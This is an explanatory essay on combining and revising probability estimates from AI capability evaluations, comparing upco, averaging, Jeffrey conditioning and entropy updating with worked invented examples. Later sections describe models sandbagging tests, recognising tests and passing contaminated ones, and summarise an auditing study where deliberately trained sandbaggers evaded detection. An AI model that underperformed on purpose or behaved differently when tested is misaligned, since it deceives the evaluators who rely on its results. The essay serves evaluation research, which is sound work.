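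In Pettigrew and Weisberg's worked example, the reader also has an opinion about a candidate for another seat. Let E be "the first candidate wins" and F "the other candidate wins". One columnist gives E a probability of 0.8, and a different columnist gives F a probability of 0.6. After each column, the reader applies upco to the candidate it discusses and uses Jeffrey conditioning for everything else:

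| | Both win | E only | F only | Neither | Total for E | Total for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| After the column on E | 6/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 | 2/11 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Then the column on F | 18/29 | 4/29 | 3/29 | 4/29 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| *Other order:* after the column on F | 9/25 | 2/25 | 6/25 | 8/25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Then the column on E | 18/29 | 4/29 | 3/29 | 4/29 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

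The starting proportions are 3:1:2:4. The column on E multiplies the first two by 8 and the others by 2, and the column on F multiplies the first and third by 6 and the others by 4. A reader who averages instead of multiplying gets a probability for "both win" of about 0.46 in one order and 0.48 in the other.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only pooling rule that guarantees the same result in both orders while meeting four conditions:

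- If one opinion stays at 1/2 and the other rises, the pooled probability rises too.
- Two opinions of 1/2 pool to 1/2.
- The pooled probability doesn't jump when an opinion changes by a tiny amount.
- Swapping the two opinions makes no difference.

Without these conditions, other rules would also make the order irrelevant. A reader who ignores every columnist ends up with the same odds in any order, and so does one who always divides their odds by the columnist's when they should multiply. Both rules violate the requirement that swapping the reader's and columnist's opinions makes no difference. Pettigrew and Weisberg call this requirement perhaps the most restrictive of the four, since one party is often better informed than the other.

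They also point out that any pooling rule assumes nothing matters except the two numbers. This is the hardest assumption to accept for AI evaluations, because an assessor usually knows something about which tests a verdict is based on and may know what the evaluators thought beforehand.

### What multiplication assumes about the evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, work out when upco gives the same answer as learning the other person's evidence. Two people each toss the same coin 20 times in private, having started with no opinion about its bias. One gets 5 heads and the other 15. Together they have 20 heads in 40 tosses, which suggests a roughly fair coin. Upco multiplies their opinions about the bias, which gives exactly the distribution that the 40 tosses would support. Averaging their opinions gives a curve with a hump near each person's estimate and a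 dip between them, where the combined evidence points.

Upco succeeds here because the tosses are independent once we fix the coin's bias and because the other person started with a uniform prior, meaning one that treats every bias as equally likely. When the other person's prior isn't uniform but is known, one can divide it out:

P(H) × Q_after(H) / Q_before(H), rescaled to sum to 1.

If the other person's prior is unknown, upco amounts to combining the two priors and then conditioning on both people's evidence. That may be acceptable if the other person's prior reflects expertise.

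Applying upco to the final probabilities in the two evaluation reports, 0.8 for K and 0.3 for A, gives D a probability of 0.35. Dividing out the evaluators' starting probability of 0.4 restores the factors of 6 and 9/14 and raises the probability of D to 0.50. Neither result depends on the order of the reports, but using upco alone amounts to assuming that the evaluators started from even odds.

The error can be much worse for a capability that seemed unlikely at first. Suppose two assessors both start with a probability of 0.05 that the model has the capability, and each raises it to 0.30 after separate tests. Upco treats any probability below one half as evidence against the capability, so it combines the two into 0.16. If the tests are independent given whether the model has the capability, the correct figure is 0.78. A safety team that used upco to pool its members' probabilities would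 end up less worried than any one of them, when the evidence should make it much more worried.

### When assessors saw the same tests

If two assessors each give K a probability of 0.8, upco multiplies their odds of 4:1 to give 16:1, or a probability of 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues call such a result "synergy" and defend it. If each assessor has separate reasons for thinking K likely, someone who learns both opinions has more reason to believe K than either assessor had alone. Averaging cannot give this result, because an average always lies between the two opinions.

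The result is still 0.94 if both assessors read the same test report. Since upco uses only the two probabilities, it cannot distinguish agreement between two lines of evidence from agreement about one. *The problem of dependency* describes the standard view of the general difficulty: evidence that isn't independent is partly redundant, and treating it as independent leads to overconfidence. The correct answer also depends on where the assessors began. If they shared a starting probability and both ended at 0.8, it is:

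| Shared starting probability | Both saw the same tests | They saw separate, independent tests | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

It isn't always obvious whether two people have the same evidence. Easwaran and colleagues discuss chicken-sexers, who are said to learn to tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. Two of them look at the same chick, and one is 70 percent sure it is male while the other is 90 percent sure. They may have responded to different cues. Upco gives 95 percent and averaging gives 80 percent, and the better answer depends on how much the cues overlap. Two graders who read the same transcript of an AI agent are in a similar position. Easwaran and colleagues present upco only as a heuristic for people who can't do the full Bayesian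 calculation, and they offer a modified version for assessors with shared background knowledge.

Geometric pooling is better suited to shared evidence. For two assessors and one yes-or-no question, it takes the square root of the product of their odds, so two opinions of 0.8 stay at 0.8. It also gives the same answer whether a panel pools its opinions before or after all its members learn of a new result. Stewart and Ojea Quintana note that averaging lacks this property. Suppose two panel members give K probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a new result has a factor of 6. If they average first, they get 0.5, which the result raises to 0.86. If they each update on the result first, they reach 0.60 and 0.96, which average 0.78. Somebody who controlled when the panel saw the result could therefore influence its verdict, a point that Stewart and Ojea Quintana credit to Dietrich and List. With geometric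 pooling, the panel ends at 0.86 in both cases. With upco, it ends at 0.86 if the members pool first and 0.97 if they pool afterwards, because the result then counts twice. But geometric pooling does not remove order effects for someone who reads one columnist after another on different topics.

Averaging can also create links between capabilities, which is a drawback for anyone assembling a whole risk profile. Suppose one assessor gives K and A a probability of 0.2 each, another gives them 0.8 each, and both consider the two capabilities unrelated. Their probabilities for D are then 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. But the averages for K and A are 0.5 each, so D would be 0.25 if the capabilities were unrelated. The averaged table therefore links K and A, although neither assessor believes they are linked. Multiplying the assessors' tables cell by cell, then rescaling the result to sum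 to 1, gives D a probability of 0.25.

Averaging is not always a fair way to settle disagreements between experts, either. An assessor might plan to adopt probability Q if only the first institute reports, adopt probability R if only the second reports, and average the two if both report. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Pooling, Products, and Priors* cites a 1995 proof that this plan is consistent only if the assessor is certain that the institutes will agree. Together, the three policies imply that Q is the best estimate of R for an assessor who knows only Q, and that R is the best estimate of Q for one who knows only R. The expected value of QR must then equal the expected values of both Q² and R², so the expected value of (Q − R)² is 0, and the assessor must be certain that Q and R are equal. In a significant range of cases, the multiplicative rule Upco can accommodate two trusted experts who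 disagree.

Asking the assessors which tests they used is better than choosing among these formulas. Suppose two assessors both started at 0.4 and saw the troubleshooting test, with its factor of 6. One also saw a test with a factor of 2 and ended at 0.89, while the other saw a test with a factor of 1/2 and ended at 0.67. Averaging their final probabilities gives 0.78, and upco gives 0.94. If the three tests are independent given whether the model has K, counting each test once gives odds of 2/3 × 6 × 2 × 1/2, which is 4:1, or 0.80.

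## Applying constraints in turn or together

Sometimes two reported probabilities have to hold at once. Suppose a panel reads both reports on the invented model, pools everything its members know, and concludes that K has a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.3. The panel needs a way to impose both figures together and work out what they imply for D. Multiplying Bayes factors doesn't do this, because it leaves K at 0.76 and A at 0.53. Jeffrey conditioning on one figure and then the other doesn't do it either, because the second step changes the probability set by the first, and D ends up at 0.28 or 0.53 depending on the order.

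A constraint is a condition that the revised probabilities must meet, such as "K has a probability of 0.8" or "the expected pass rate is 0.3". Many sets of probabilities usually meet the same constraint, so an assessor also needs a rule for choosing among them. The best-known rule is to choose the set closest to the old probabilities.

### The smallest revision

The rule measures closeness by relative entropy, which for old probabilities p and new probabilities q is

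Σ q(w) ln[q(w)/p(w)],

where w runs over every possibility, such as the four cells for K and A. The assessor picks the q with the lowest relative entropy among those that meet the constraint. The idea behind this, which *The Inferential Design of Entropy and its Application to Quantum Measurements* (2018) calls the principle of minimal updating, is that probabilities should change only as far as the new information requires.

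Jeffrey conditioning is a special case. For any partition E₁, … , Eₙ, we can split the relative entropy into two parts:

Σᵢ q(Eᵢ) ln[q(Eᵢ)/p(Eᵢ)] + Σᵢ q(Eᵢ) Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the relative entropy between the new and old probabilities conditional on Eᵢ. If the constraint specifies every q(Eᵢ), the left-hand part is fixed. The right-hand part is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the conditional probabilities don't change. So the smallest revision is rigid, which gives Jeffrey's formula. If the constraint gives one Eᵢ a probability of 1, the result is Bayesian conditioning.

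Rigidity now follows from choosing to change the probabilities as little as possible, but it is no safer to assume when a report on K is also evidence about A.

Caticha (2008), in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, derives both rules from a joint distribution for an unknown quantity and the data that might bear on it. Observing the data exactly leads to Bayes' rule, and learning only a distribution for the data leads to Jeffrey's. The method also accepts something that neither rule can use, which is a bare average. If the constraint is that a quantity f must have a certain expected value, the smallest revision is

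q(w) = p(w) e^(βf(w)) / Z,

where β is the number that produces the required average and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

### Both figures at once

The panel's figures restrict the probability of D to between 0.1 and 0.3. It can't exceed 0.3, the total for A. It can't be below 0.1 because 0.8 and 0.3 sum to 1.1, and the two capabilities must overlap by at least the amount above 1. Each value in this range corresponds to exactly one table.

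To choose among these tables, we can use the odds ratio, which measures how strongly K and A are linked. It is the odds on A given K divided by the odds on A given not K, and in the starting table it is (0.30 × 0.50)/(0.10 × 0.10) = 15. The smallest revision multiplies both K cells by one number and both A cells by another, then rescales. These numbers cancel in the odds ratio, so it stays at 15. With d for the new probability of D, "K only" is 0.8 − d, "A only" is 0.3 − d and "neither" is d − 0.1. Therefore

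d(d − 0.1) / [(0.8 − d)(0.3 − d)] = 15,

and d is about 0.293.

| | K and A (D) | K only | A only | Neither | Relative entropy from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| K = 0.8 and A = 0.3, odds ratio 15 | 0.293 | 0.507 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.61 |
| K = 0.8 and A = 0.3, K and A unrelated | 0.240 | 0.560 | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.70 |

Order can't affect this answer, because the panel imposes both figures in one step. D should be 0.29 for the panel, which considered everything before settling on its figures, but 0.50 for somebody who has read only the two original reports, whose evaluators worked separately. The table links K and A, so the joint calculation can keep K up and A down only by overstating the evidence. In effect, it uses Bayes factors of about 13 for K and 0.19 for A, whereas the evaluators' evidence supported 6 and 0.64.

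### Cycling through the constraints

With more capabilities, solving the equations directly becomes awkward. Iterative proportional fitting reaches the same answer by repeating Jeffrey conditioning. The assessor sets K to 0.8, then A to 0.3, then K to 0.8 again, and continues until neither step makes much difference:

| Step | D | Total for K | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
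| K set to 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| A set to 0.3 | 0.284 | 0.666 | 0.300 |
| K set to 0.8 | 0.341 | 0.800 | 0.351 |
| A set to 0.3 | 0.292 | 0.786 | 0.300 |
| K set to 0.8 | 0.297 | 0.800 | 0.305 |
| A set to 0.3 | 0.293 | 0.799 | 0.300 |

*Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (Brossard and Leuridan, 2016) reports that Kruithof introduced the procedure in 1937 to estimate telephone traffic between exchanges. Csiszár proved in 1975 that the cycle converges to the smallest revision that meets all the constraints, provided that some revision can meet them without giving probability to anything the starting table ruled out. An assessor who starts with A also ends at 0.293, although their first pass gives 0.53. In this setting, the result of Jeffrey conditioning depends on the order of the constraints when the assessor stops after a single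 pass.

Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010), in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, adapt the procedure to networks of linked variables. They warn against the shortcut of converting each required probability into a likelihood ratio and multiplying the ratios in. In their example, the final probabilities of two variables should be 0.7 and 0.3, but the shortcut gives about 0.71 and 0.28. The error is small there because the variables are only weakly linked, but it is much larger for K and A.

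The closest distribution also depends on the measure of distance. Peng and colleagues prove that a single Jeffrey update also minimises total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in the cells. They state that the same is true of cycling through several constraints, but the running example is a counterexample. Setting D to 0.30 and "A only" to 0 meets both of the panel's figures with a total change of 0.80, while the relative-entropy answer has a total change of about 0.81. The two answers give nearly the same value for D, but minimising total variation gives zero probability to a model with A but not K, which nobody on the panel believes is impossible.

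### When the constraints contradict each other

Totals for K and A can't conflict if all four cells start above 0, because the table in which K and A are independent always meets both. They can conflict if a cell starts at 0. Suppose an assessor is certain that a model has at least one of the two capabilities, and gives "both", "K only" and "A only" a probability of 1/3 each. If reports then put K and A at 1/3 each, "neither" must have a probability of at least 1/3, but the assessor has ruled it out.

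Brossard and Leuridan work through a table with these numbers. The cycle never converges to a single table. The probabilities approach 1/3 on "K only" and 2/3 on "A only" after each K step, and the reverse after each A step. Starting with the other constraint leads to the same two tables. The probability of D falls towards 0 in both, so an assessor who tracked only D would see it converge to a reassuring number and could miss the contradiction.

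Reports can also conflict when no cell is 0. Vomlel (2003), in *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model*, discusses three yes-or-no variables, which we can take to be K, A and a third capability, C, each present with a probability of one half. One report gives a 70 percent chance that K and A match, meaning that the model has both or neither. Another gives the same figure for A and C, and a third gives only 30 percent for K and C. Each report is reasonable alone, but the three can't all be true. If K and C differ, A must differ from one of them, so the probability that K and C differ is at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the third report puts it at 0.7.

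Vomlel proposes an algorithm that converges even in such cases. It searches for the joint distribution that minimises a weighted sum of the relative entropies between the reports and the corresponding parts of that distribution. The weights can reflect the credibility of each source or the amount of data behind it. With equal weights, the minimising distribution puts the three chances of matching at 67, 67 and 33 percent.

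A compromise is reasonable if the reports conflict because of small errors. Vomlel cites work by Osherson and colleagues, who argue that a consistent model fitted to someone's inconsistent judgements is often closer to the real frequencies than the judgements themselves. But if the conflict has a specific cause, such as two teams defining K differently or testing different versions of the AI model, the assessor should find that cause before weighting the reports.

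### Which constraints still hold?

Even when no compromise is needed, imposing every constraint together is wrong if some of them are out of date. In *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, Giffin and Caticha (2007) base the choice between applying constraints in turn and applying them together on whether probabilities that violate the old constraint are acceptable once a new one arrives. If they are, the new constraint supersedes the old one, and the analyst applies them in turn. The old constraint still has some influence, because it shaped the probabilities that the analyst revises to meet the new one. If the old constraint remains valid, the analyst applies both together so that the revised probabilities meet both.

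On this view, the difference between the two procedures' answers is not a defect, because the procedures describe different states of information. The problem never arises with results of separate experiments, because each result concerns its own observation and a second experiment cannot change what someone saw in the first.

If an assessor sets K to 0.8 and then learns that both figures must hold, they can still impose both on the revised table. The result is the same as imposing both on the original table, because setting K to 0.8 left the odds ratio at 15. D still ends at 0.293.

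Giffin and Caticha illustrate the criterion with a factory that makes loaded dice. The dice differ because quality control is poor, but on average face 2 is twice as likely to come up as face 5. Someone buys one die and tosses it many times. The tosses take precedence over the factory's average because they are evidence about this particular die. The buyer therefore uses the average to set initial probabilities and then updates on the tosses, and the average matters less as the tosses accumulate.

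The factory also hires an engineer to study its output as a whole. The engineer knows the same average and tosses dice chosen at random from the production line. The average and the tosses both concern the factory, and the tosses do not replace the average. The engineer therefore applies them together, so that the final probabilities still satisfy the average.

In both cases the final probabilities are proportional to

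p(θ) × p(tosses | θ) × e^(βf(θ)),

where θ stands for the chances of the six faces. The buyer chooses β so that the average holds before the tosses, and the engineer chooses it so that the average holds afterwards.

The criterion is useful because it makes the order of updating depend on which information is current rather than on the order in which someone reads the reports. It doesn't cover the original running example, where the 0.3 for A neither supersedes the 0.8 for K nor holds alongside it, so the assessor should use Bayes factors there instead.

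### A group average and five trials

The buyer and the engineer can differ greatly. Suppose an AI model's pass rate on some task is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and an assessor initially considers these equally likely. Similar models have an average pass rate of 0.3. This model passes four of five trials, which we assume are independent given its pass rate.

| | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.9 | Mean |
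|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Average of 0.3 imposed | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.30 |
| Then four passes in five | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.69 |
| *Other order:* four passes in five | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.677 | 0.77 |
| Then average of 0.3 imposed | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.003 | 0.30 |

Giffin and Caticha note that applying the data first and the average second gives the same result as applying them together, so the last row is also the engineer's answer. The adjustment needed to restore the average, measured by β, is about −2.1 before the trials and −14.7 after them.

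For this one model, 0.69 is right. The average was a reasonable starting point for an untested model, but an individual model need not match its group. Forcing the mean back to 0.30 in effect discards the trials, because the mean would have been 0.30 whatever their results. After this adjustment, a pass rate of 0.1 has a probability of one half, although a model with that rate would pass exactly four of five trials only about once in 2,200 attempts. The probability of a 0.9 pass rate falls from 0.116 before the trials to 0.003, even though the model passed four of the five.

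The average for the group is still 0.30. If that average comes from many models, five trials on one of them hardly change it. The other figures in the last row are harder to interpret because the calculation assumes that all five trials share one pass rate, which would be wrong if five different models had each made one attempt. A hierarchical model gives each AI model its own pass rate within a group, so it distinguishes the group's average from each model's pass rate.

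Even the 0.69 depends on how pass rates are spread across the group, which the evidence doesn't settle. An average of 0.3 could come from a group split evenly between pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and this model's expected pass rate after the trials would then be 0.50. It could also come from a group with three-quarters of its models at 0.1 and the rest at 0.9, which would make the expected pass rate 0.90. Minimizing relative entropy gives a spread between these two because that spread is closest to the equal starting probabilities. Evaluators who publish a group average should therefore publish the spread as well.

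### Models that change between tests

Developers often retrain a model or add safeguards between tests. An assessor then has to ask whether each older result still holds, as Giffin and Caticha ask of earlier constraints.

It helps to follow a precaution that they recommend for repeated experiments, which is to treat the quantity measured each time as a separate variable. Let K₁ be "version 1 has K" and K₂ be "version 2 has K". A sound finding about K₁ stays sound after retraining, but its relevance to K₂ depends on what the retraining did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with K keeps it with probability 0.95, and that a model without K gains it with probability 0.30. If the probability of K₁ was 0.8, the probability of K₂ is

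0.95 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.82.

If the probability of K₁ was 0.1, the same calculation gives about 0.37. The alarming result carries over almost unchanged, while the reassuring one becomes much less reassuring. We should expect this when further training adds capabilities more often than it removes them. Training designed to remove dangerous knowledge could have the opposite effect, if it works.

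The result for version 1 is thus a starting point for version 2, much as the factory's average is for a single die. The assessor applies the evidence from a test of version 2 afterwards, even if they read the report on that test first.

Safeguards such as refusal training and answer filters can prevent users from getting dangerous help without removing the model's knowledge. Suppose a model passes the troubleshooting test, its developer adds safeguards, and it then refuses most of the same questions. The earlier result no longer shows what an ordinary user can obtain, but it is still evidence about K, which matters if someone steals the model or gets around the safeguards. The assessor should keep the high probability for K, because the refusals don't test what the model knows, and add a separate, low probability that users can reach that knowledge.

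The reverse mistake is also possible. Anthropic's red teamers mostly used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training. Their findings are relevant to what the underlying model can do, but are a poor guide to how often the released product would help someone.

New tools can make some test results obsolete without affecting others. If a model failed a test of long tasks before the developer gave it a better way to store notes, that failure is weak evidence about the current system, but a pass on a troubleshooting test that used no tools is still valid evidence.

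When it is unclear whether an older figure still holds, the assessor can calculate the result under each assumption. Suppose the 0.8 for K came from an earlier version, and the 0.3 for A is a final probability for the current one that takes all the evidence into account. If the 0.8 is obsolete, applying the figures in turn gives probabilities of 0.67 for K and 0.28 for D. If it still holds, K stays at 0.8 and D is 0.29. The assumption therefore changes the probability of K considerably but has almost no effect on that of D.

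### Objections to entropy updating

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013) examines his example in detail. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in a war game, is lost. Her side holds the Blue half of the map and the enemy holds the Red half, and each half contains a headquarters area and a second area. She gives each area a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Red headquarters area. The radio fails before she hears any more.

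Most people think the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2, since the message concerned only Red territory. Minimizing relative entropy raises it to about 0.53. Any other odds in the message, except even ones, would also raise it, so Judy could apparently have raised it before the message arrived, just from knowing that such a message was coming. Van Fraassen joked that she seemed to be thinking wishfully.

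A report on an AI model could easily state that, among models with K, only half have A. Suppose the assessor had p(A | K) = 0.75 and must now lower it to 0.5. Entropy updating makes the smallest revision that does this, which lowers the probability of K from 0.40 to 0.37, although nobody has learned anything about whether this model has K. The probability of D is then 0.18, compared with 0.20 if K stays at 0.40.

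The intuitive answer to Judy's problem, that the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, also has a difficulty. If headquarters had ruled out one of the Red areas completely, ordinary conditioning would raise that probability to 2/3. It seems odd for it to stay at 1/2 for every other message and jump only for this one.

Grove and Halpern avoid this by treating the message as a fact about what headquarters believes. They assume that headquarters would have sent a message of the same form whatever the odds, that Judy trusts it, and that she starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities headquarters might hold. Conditioning on the message then leaves the probability of Blue at 1/2, whatever odds the message gives. They admit that other assumptions would give different answers, and that "uniform" has several possible meanings here. They conclude that no mechanical rule can replace careful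 thought about where a message came from.

A result by Grünwald and Halpern applies to constraints like K = 0.8 and A = 0.3. Suppose a panel could issue either of two reports, each giving a probability for K and one for A. Entropy updating can agree with conditioning on the report in both cases only if, for each report, imposing one of its probabilities also makes the other hold. That does not happen here, because setting K to 0.8 leaves A at 0.63 rather than 0.3.

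In the running example, the tables an assessor might hold after hearing from the panel must again average to the starting table. If the panel has a one in ten chance of announcing 0.8 and 0.3, and the assessor's table then has an odds ratio of 15, the table for the other report must have an odds ratio of about 27. Entropy updating breaks this requirement because it would give an odds ratio of 15 for either report.

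Several proofs, beginning with one by Shore and Johnson in 1980, derive entropy updating from a few general principles, which Grove and Halpern find plausible but not compelling. Giffin and Caticha defend the rule on more practical grounds. They argue that one could always invent a larger set of possibilities in which to condition, but that this set would be imaginary and it is safer to use the information as it comes. Their argument is persuasive when nobody can find out how a figure arose, but less so when the assessor can ask the panel.

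Grünwald and Halpern also identify a large class of cases in which entropy updating comes close to conditioning on the report, namely those where the constraint is the observed average of many outcomes. A figure that a panel reached by discussion isn't an average of this kind. But the panel's two figures imply that D is between 0.10 and 0.30 however K and A are linked, so an organisation that restricts models only when D is above 0.5 can decide without choosing an updating rule.

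## When a later finding discredits an earlier test

Retraining can make a sound test result out of date, but evaluators may also discover later that a result was never sound. Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous capability, and someone then notices that the grading script marked every answer wrong. The result is no longer a reason to think that the model lacks the capability. But the fault isn't evidence that the model has it either, because the script would have failed any model.

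This is an undercutting finding. A pass on a second test would be evidence in the opposite direction, and could move the probability well above its starting point. An undercutting finding should only return the probability to what it would have been without the discredited test. Several kinds of discovery can have this effect:

| Finding | Result it discredits |
|---|---|
| The model was sandbagging | A failure |
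| The elicitation was weak | A failure |
| The test items and answers were in the training data | A pass |
| The model recognised the test as a test | Good behaviour, and sometimes a failure |
| The grader made mistakes | Either |

When a test for a dangerous capability is discredited, it is usually more worrying if the model had failed to show the capability, because the developer may already have released the model based on that result.

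### How easily can evaluators find these faults?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that sandbagging was difficult to detect in a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least ten percentage points below their ability on at least one test, and three were benign but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

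Five models are far too few to estimate error rates. Still, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models, so on these figures a flag was no evidence of sandbagging.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagging model to its full score. But training sometimes raised the benign models' scores too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

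Evaluators estimating capability don't need to resolve that ambiguity before replacing a doubtful failure. The higher score is a new result about what the model can do, whatever caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for the short term. They also warn that people had deliberately trained these models to underperform, and that a model which came to sandbag in some other way might be harder to restore. Their experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models sandbag.

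Weak elicitation can also lower a score substantially. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes an automated test of AI research skills that the company ran with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. The model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that the model, using current or near-future scaffolds, could replace an entry-level remote researcher, but some thought that it could with a sufficiently powerful scaffold. A low score with a standard scaffold may therefore be weak evidence about what somebody more determined could achieve, although one comparison can't show how much scaffolds usually matter.

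Awareness of being tested is harder to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic tried inhibiting Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated and then testing its conduct and its knowledge of biology. If a model's results are much the same with and without this intervention, its awareness of the test probably did not produce them.

### A failed test by a model that may not have tried

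Let C be the statement that the model has a dangerous capability, and V the statement that it tried on the test. In this invented example, an assessor gives C a probability of 0.4 and V a probability of 0.9, and considers them independent. A model that has the capability and tries fails the test with probability 0.10, and any other model fails with probability 0.95.

| | C and V | C only | V only | Neither | Total for C | Total for V |
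|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| The model fails | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.797 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.852 |
| Then V turns out false | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| *Other order:* V is false | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Then the model fails | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 |

The failure lowers the probability of C to 0.115. Learning that the model did not try restores it to 0.4, because a model that isn't trying fails 95 percent of the time whether or not it has C. The assessor reaches 0.4 whichever finding comes first, as Bayesian conditioning guarantees.

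Now suppose that the assessor sees only the evaluators' verdict that C has a probability of 0.115, and applies Jeffrey conditioning to the partition "C" and "not C":

| | C and V | C only | V only | Neither | Total for C | Total for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C set to 0.115 | 0.103 | 0.011 | 0.797 | 0.089 | 0.115 | 0.900 |
| Then V turns out false | 0 | 0.115 | 0 | 0.885 | 0.115 | 0 |

This time the discovery has no effect on C. The assessor remains nearly 89 percent sure that the model lacks the capability, on the basis of a test they know to be worthless.

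The two methods agree on the cells in which the model lacks C, but they divide the 0.115 that remains for C differently. Conditioning on the failure splits it almost evenly between trying and not trying, because a model that has C and still failed probably didn't try. Jeffrey conditioning on C alone keeps the original ratio of nine to one.

### Why the later finding has no effect

This happens with any numbers, and the proof is short. In it, p stands for the probabilities before the test and q for those after the update on C.

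1. C and V were independent before the test, so p(V | C) = p(V | not C) = p(V).
2. Rigidity keeps the probabilities conditional on C and on not C unchanged, so q(V | C) = p(V | C) and q(V | not C) = p(V | not C).
3. Both new conditional probabilities therefore equal p(V), and so does their weighted average, q(V).
4. C and V are thus still independent after the update, which means that q(C | not V) = q(C).

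If a finding is irrelevant to C before a rigid update on C, it is still irrelevant afterwards. But a finding that undercuts a test is typically irrelevant to C before the test and relevant after it. For example, someone who hasn't seen a test's result wouldn't change their estimate of a model's skill in biology on learning that the model didn't try on that test.

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg argues that neither Bayesian nor Jeffrey conditioning can meet two widely held requirements for a rule of learning at the same time. One is that updates commute. The other, confirmational holism, is that what an experience supports should depend on one's background beliefs.

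Suppose the viewer glances at a jellybean, raises the probability that it is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and then learns that a tinted lamp makes every bean look red. The lamp was irrelevant to the bean's colour before the glance, so by the proof it is still irrelevant afterwards, and the probability stays at 0.8. If the viewer had known about the lamp first, they would sensibly have ignored the glance and stayed at 0.1. So the answer depends on the order of the evidence when a viewer uses background beliefs to decide how to respond to each glance.

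The viewer can reach the same result in either order by giving the glance the same Bayes factor in both, here 36. But then a viewer who already knows that the lamp makes everything look red must still let the bean's red appearance raise their confidence that it is red to 80 percent.

The failed test has the same problem. Its Bayes factor for C, averaged over whether the model tried, is 0.185/0.95, or about 0.19. An assessor who applies this factor mechanically will end at 0.115 whether they learn about V first or last. That answer is wrong, even though Wagner's theorem on equal Bayes factors ensures that both orders give the same result.

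An assessor who has recorded a separate factor for every report can cross out the factor for a discredited test. In the running example with K and A, suppose the answers to the troubleshooting test turn out to be in the training data, and a model without K would have passed as often as a model with it. The factor of 6 for K becomes 1, so only report 2 still counts and the probability of D falls from 0.50 to about 0.23. A colleague who had fixed the probability of K at 0.8 would still have D at 0.53 if their table treated the leak as irrelevant to both capabilities.

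Crossing out a factor is good practice, but someone has to make that correction from outside the updating rule. It also works only if the test was entirely worthless, which is seldom clear.

### Adding the test's validity to the model

The usual reply to Weisberg is that the example applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that rigidity clearly fails for the partition Weisberg uses, and that with a suitable partition a later finding can undo an earlier update. Rigidity also fails in the case of the failed test. Among models with C, the probability of having tried should fall from 0.90 to about 0.49 after a failure, so an assessor who keeps it at 0.90 has made a mistake even before learning anything about V.

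A suitable partition for this test needs only two alternatives, "the model has C and tried" and everything else. Rigidity holds because the chance of failing depends only on whether the model both has C and tried. The failure lowers the probability of the first alternative from 0.36 to 0.056. Jeffrey conditioning then multiplies each of the other three cells by 0.944/0.64, or about 1.48, which reproduces the second row of the first table. Learning that V is false then restores the probability of C to 0.4.

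When the chance of failing differs in all four cells, the assessor has to set new probabilities for all four. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends this method in general. It uses conjunctions such as "C and V" as the alternatives, as Jeffrey had proposed for experiences that affect several statements at once. Jeffrey's rule cannot create a link between an alternative in the partition and a statement outside it, but the new probabilities of the conjunctions can link C to V directly.

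The drawback is that most of the reasoning has to happen before the rule is applied, because the new probabilities for the conjunctions already specify how C and V are linked. Miller sees this as a strength. He argues that conditioning is only one part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part, which supplies the inputs, need not preserve independence. His account gives someone looking at a jellybean little guidance about what the inputs should be. Evaluators have more to go on, because they can estimate how often models of each kind would fail and calculate the four probabilities from those estimates.

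A joint table can also be used when the doubt is only partial. Suppose that, after the failure, a review of the transcripts lowers the probability that the model tried from 0.85 to 0.5. The probability of C is about 0.066 if the model tried and 0.4 if it did not, so the overall probability of C rises to 0.5 × 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.23.

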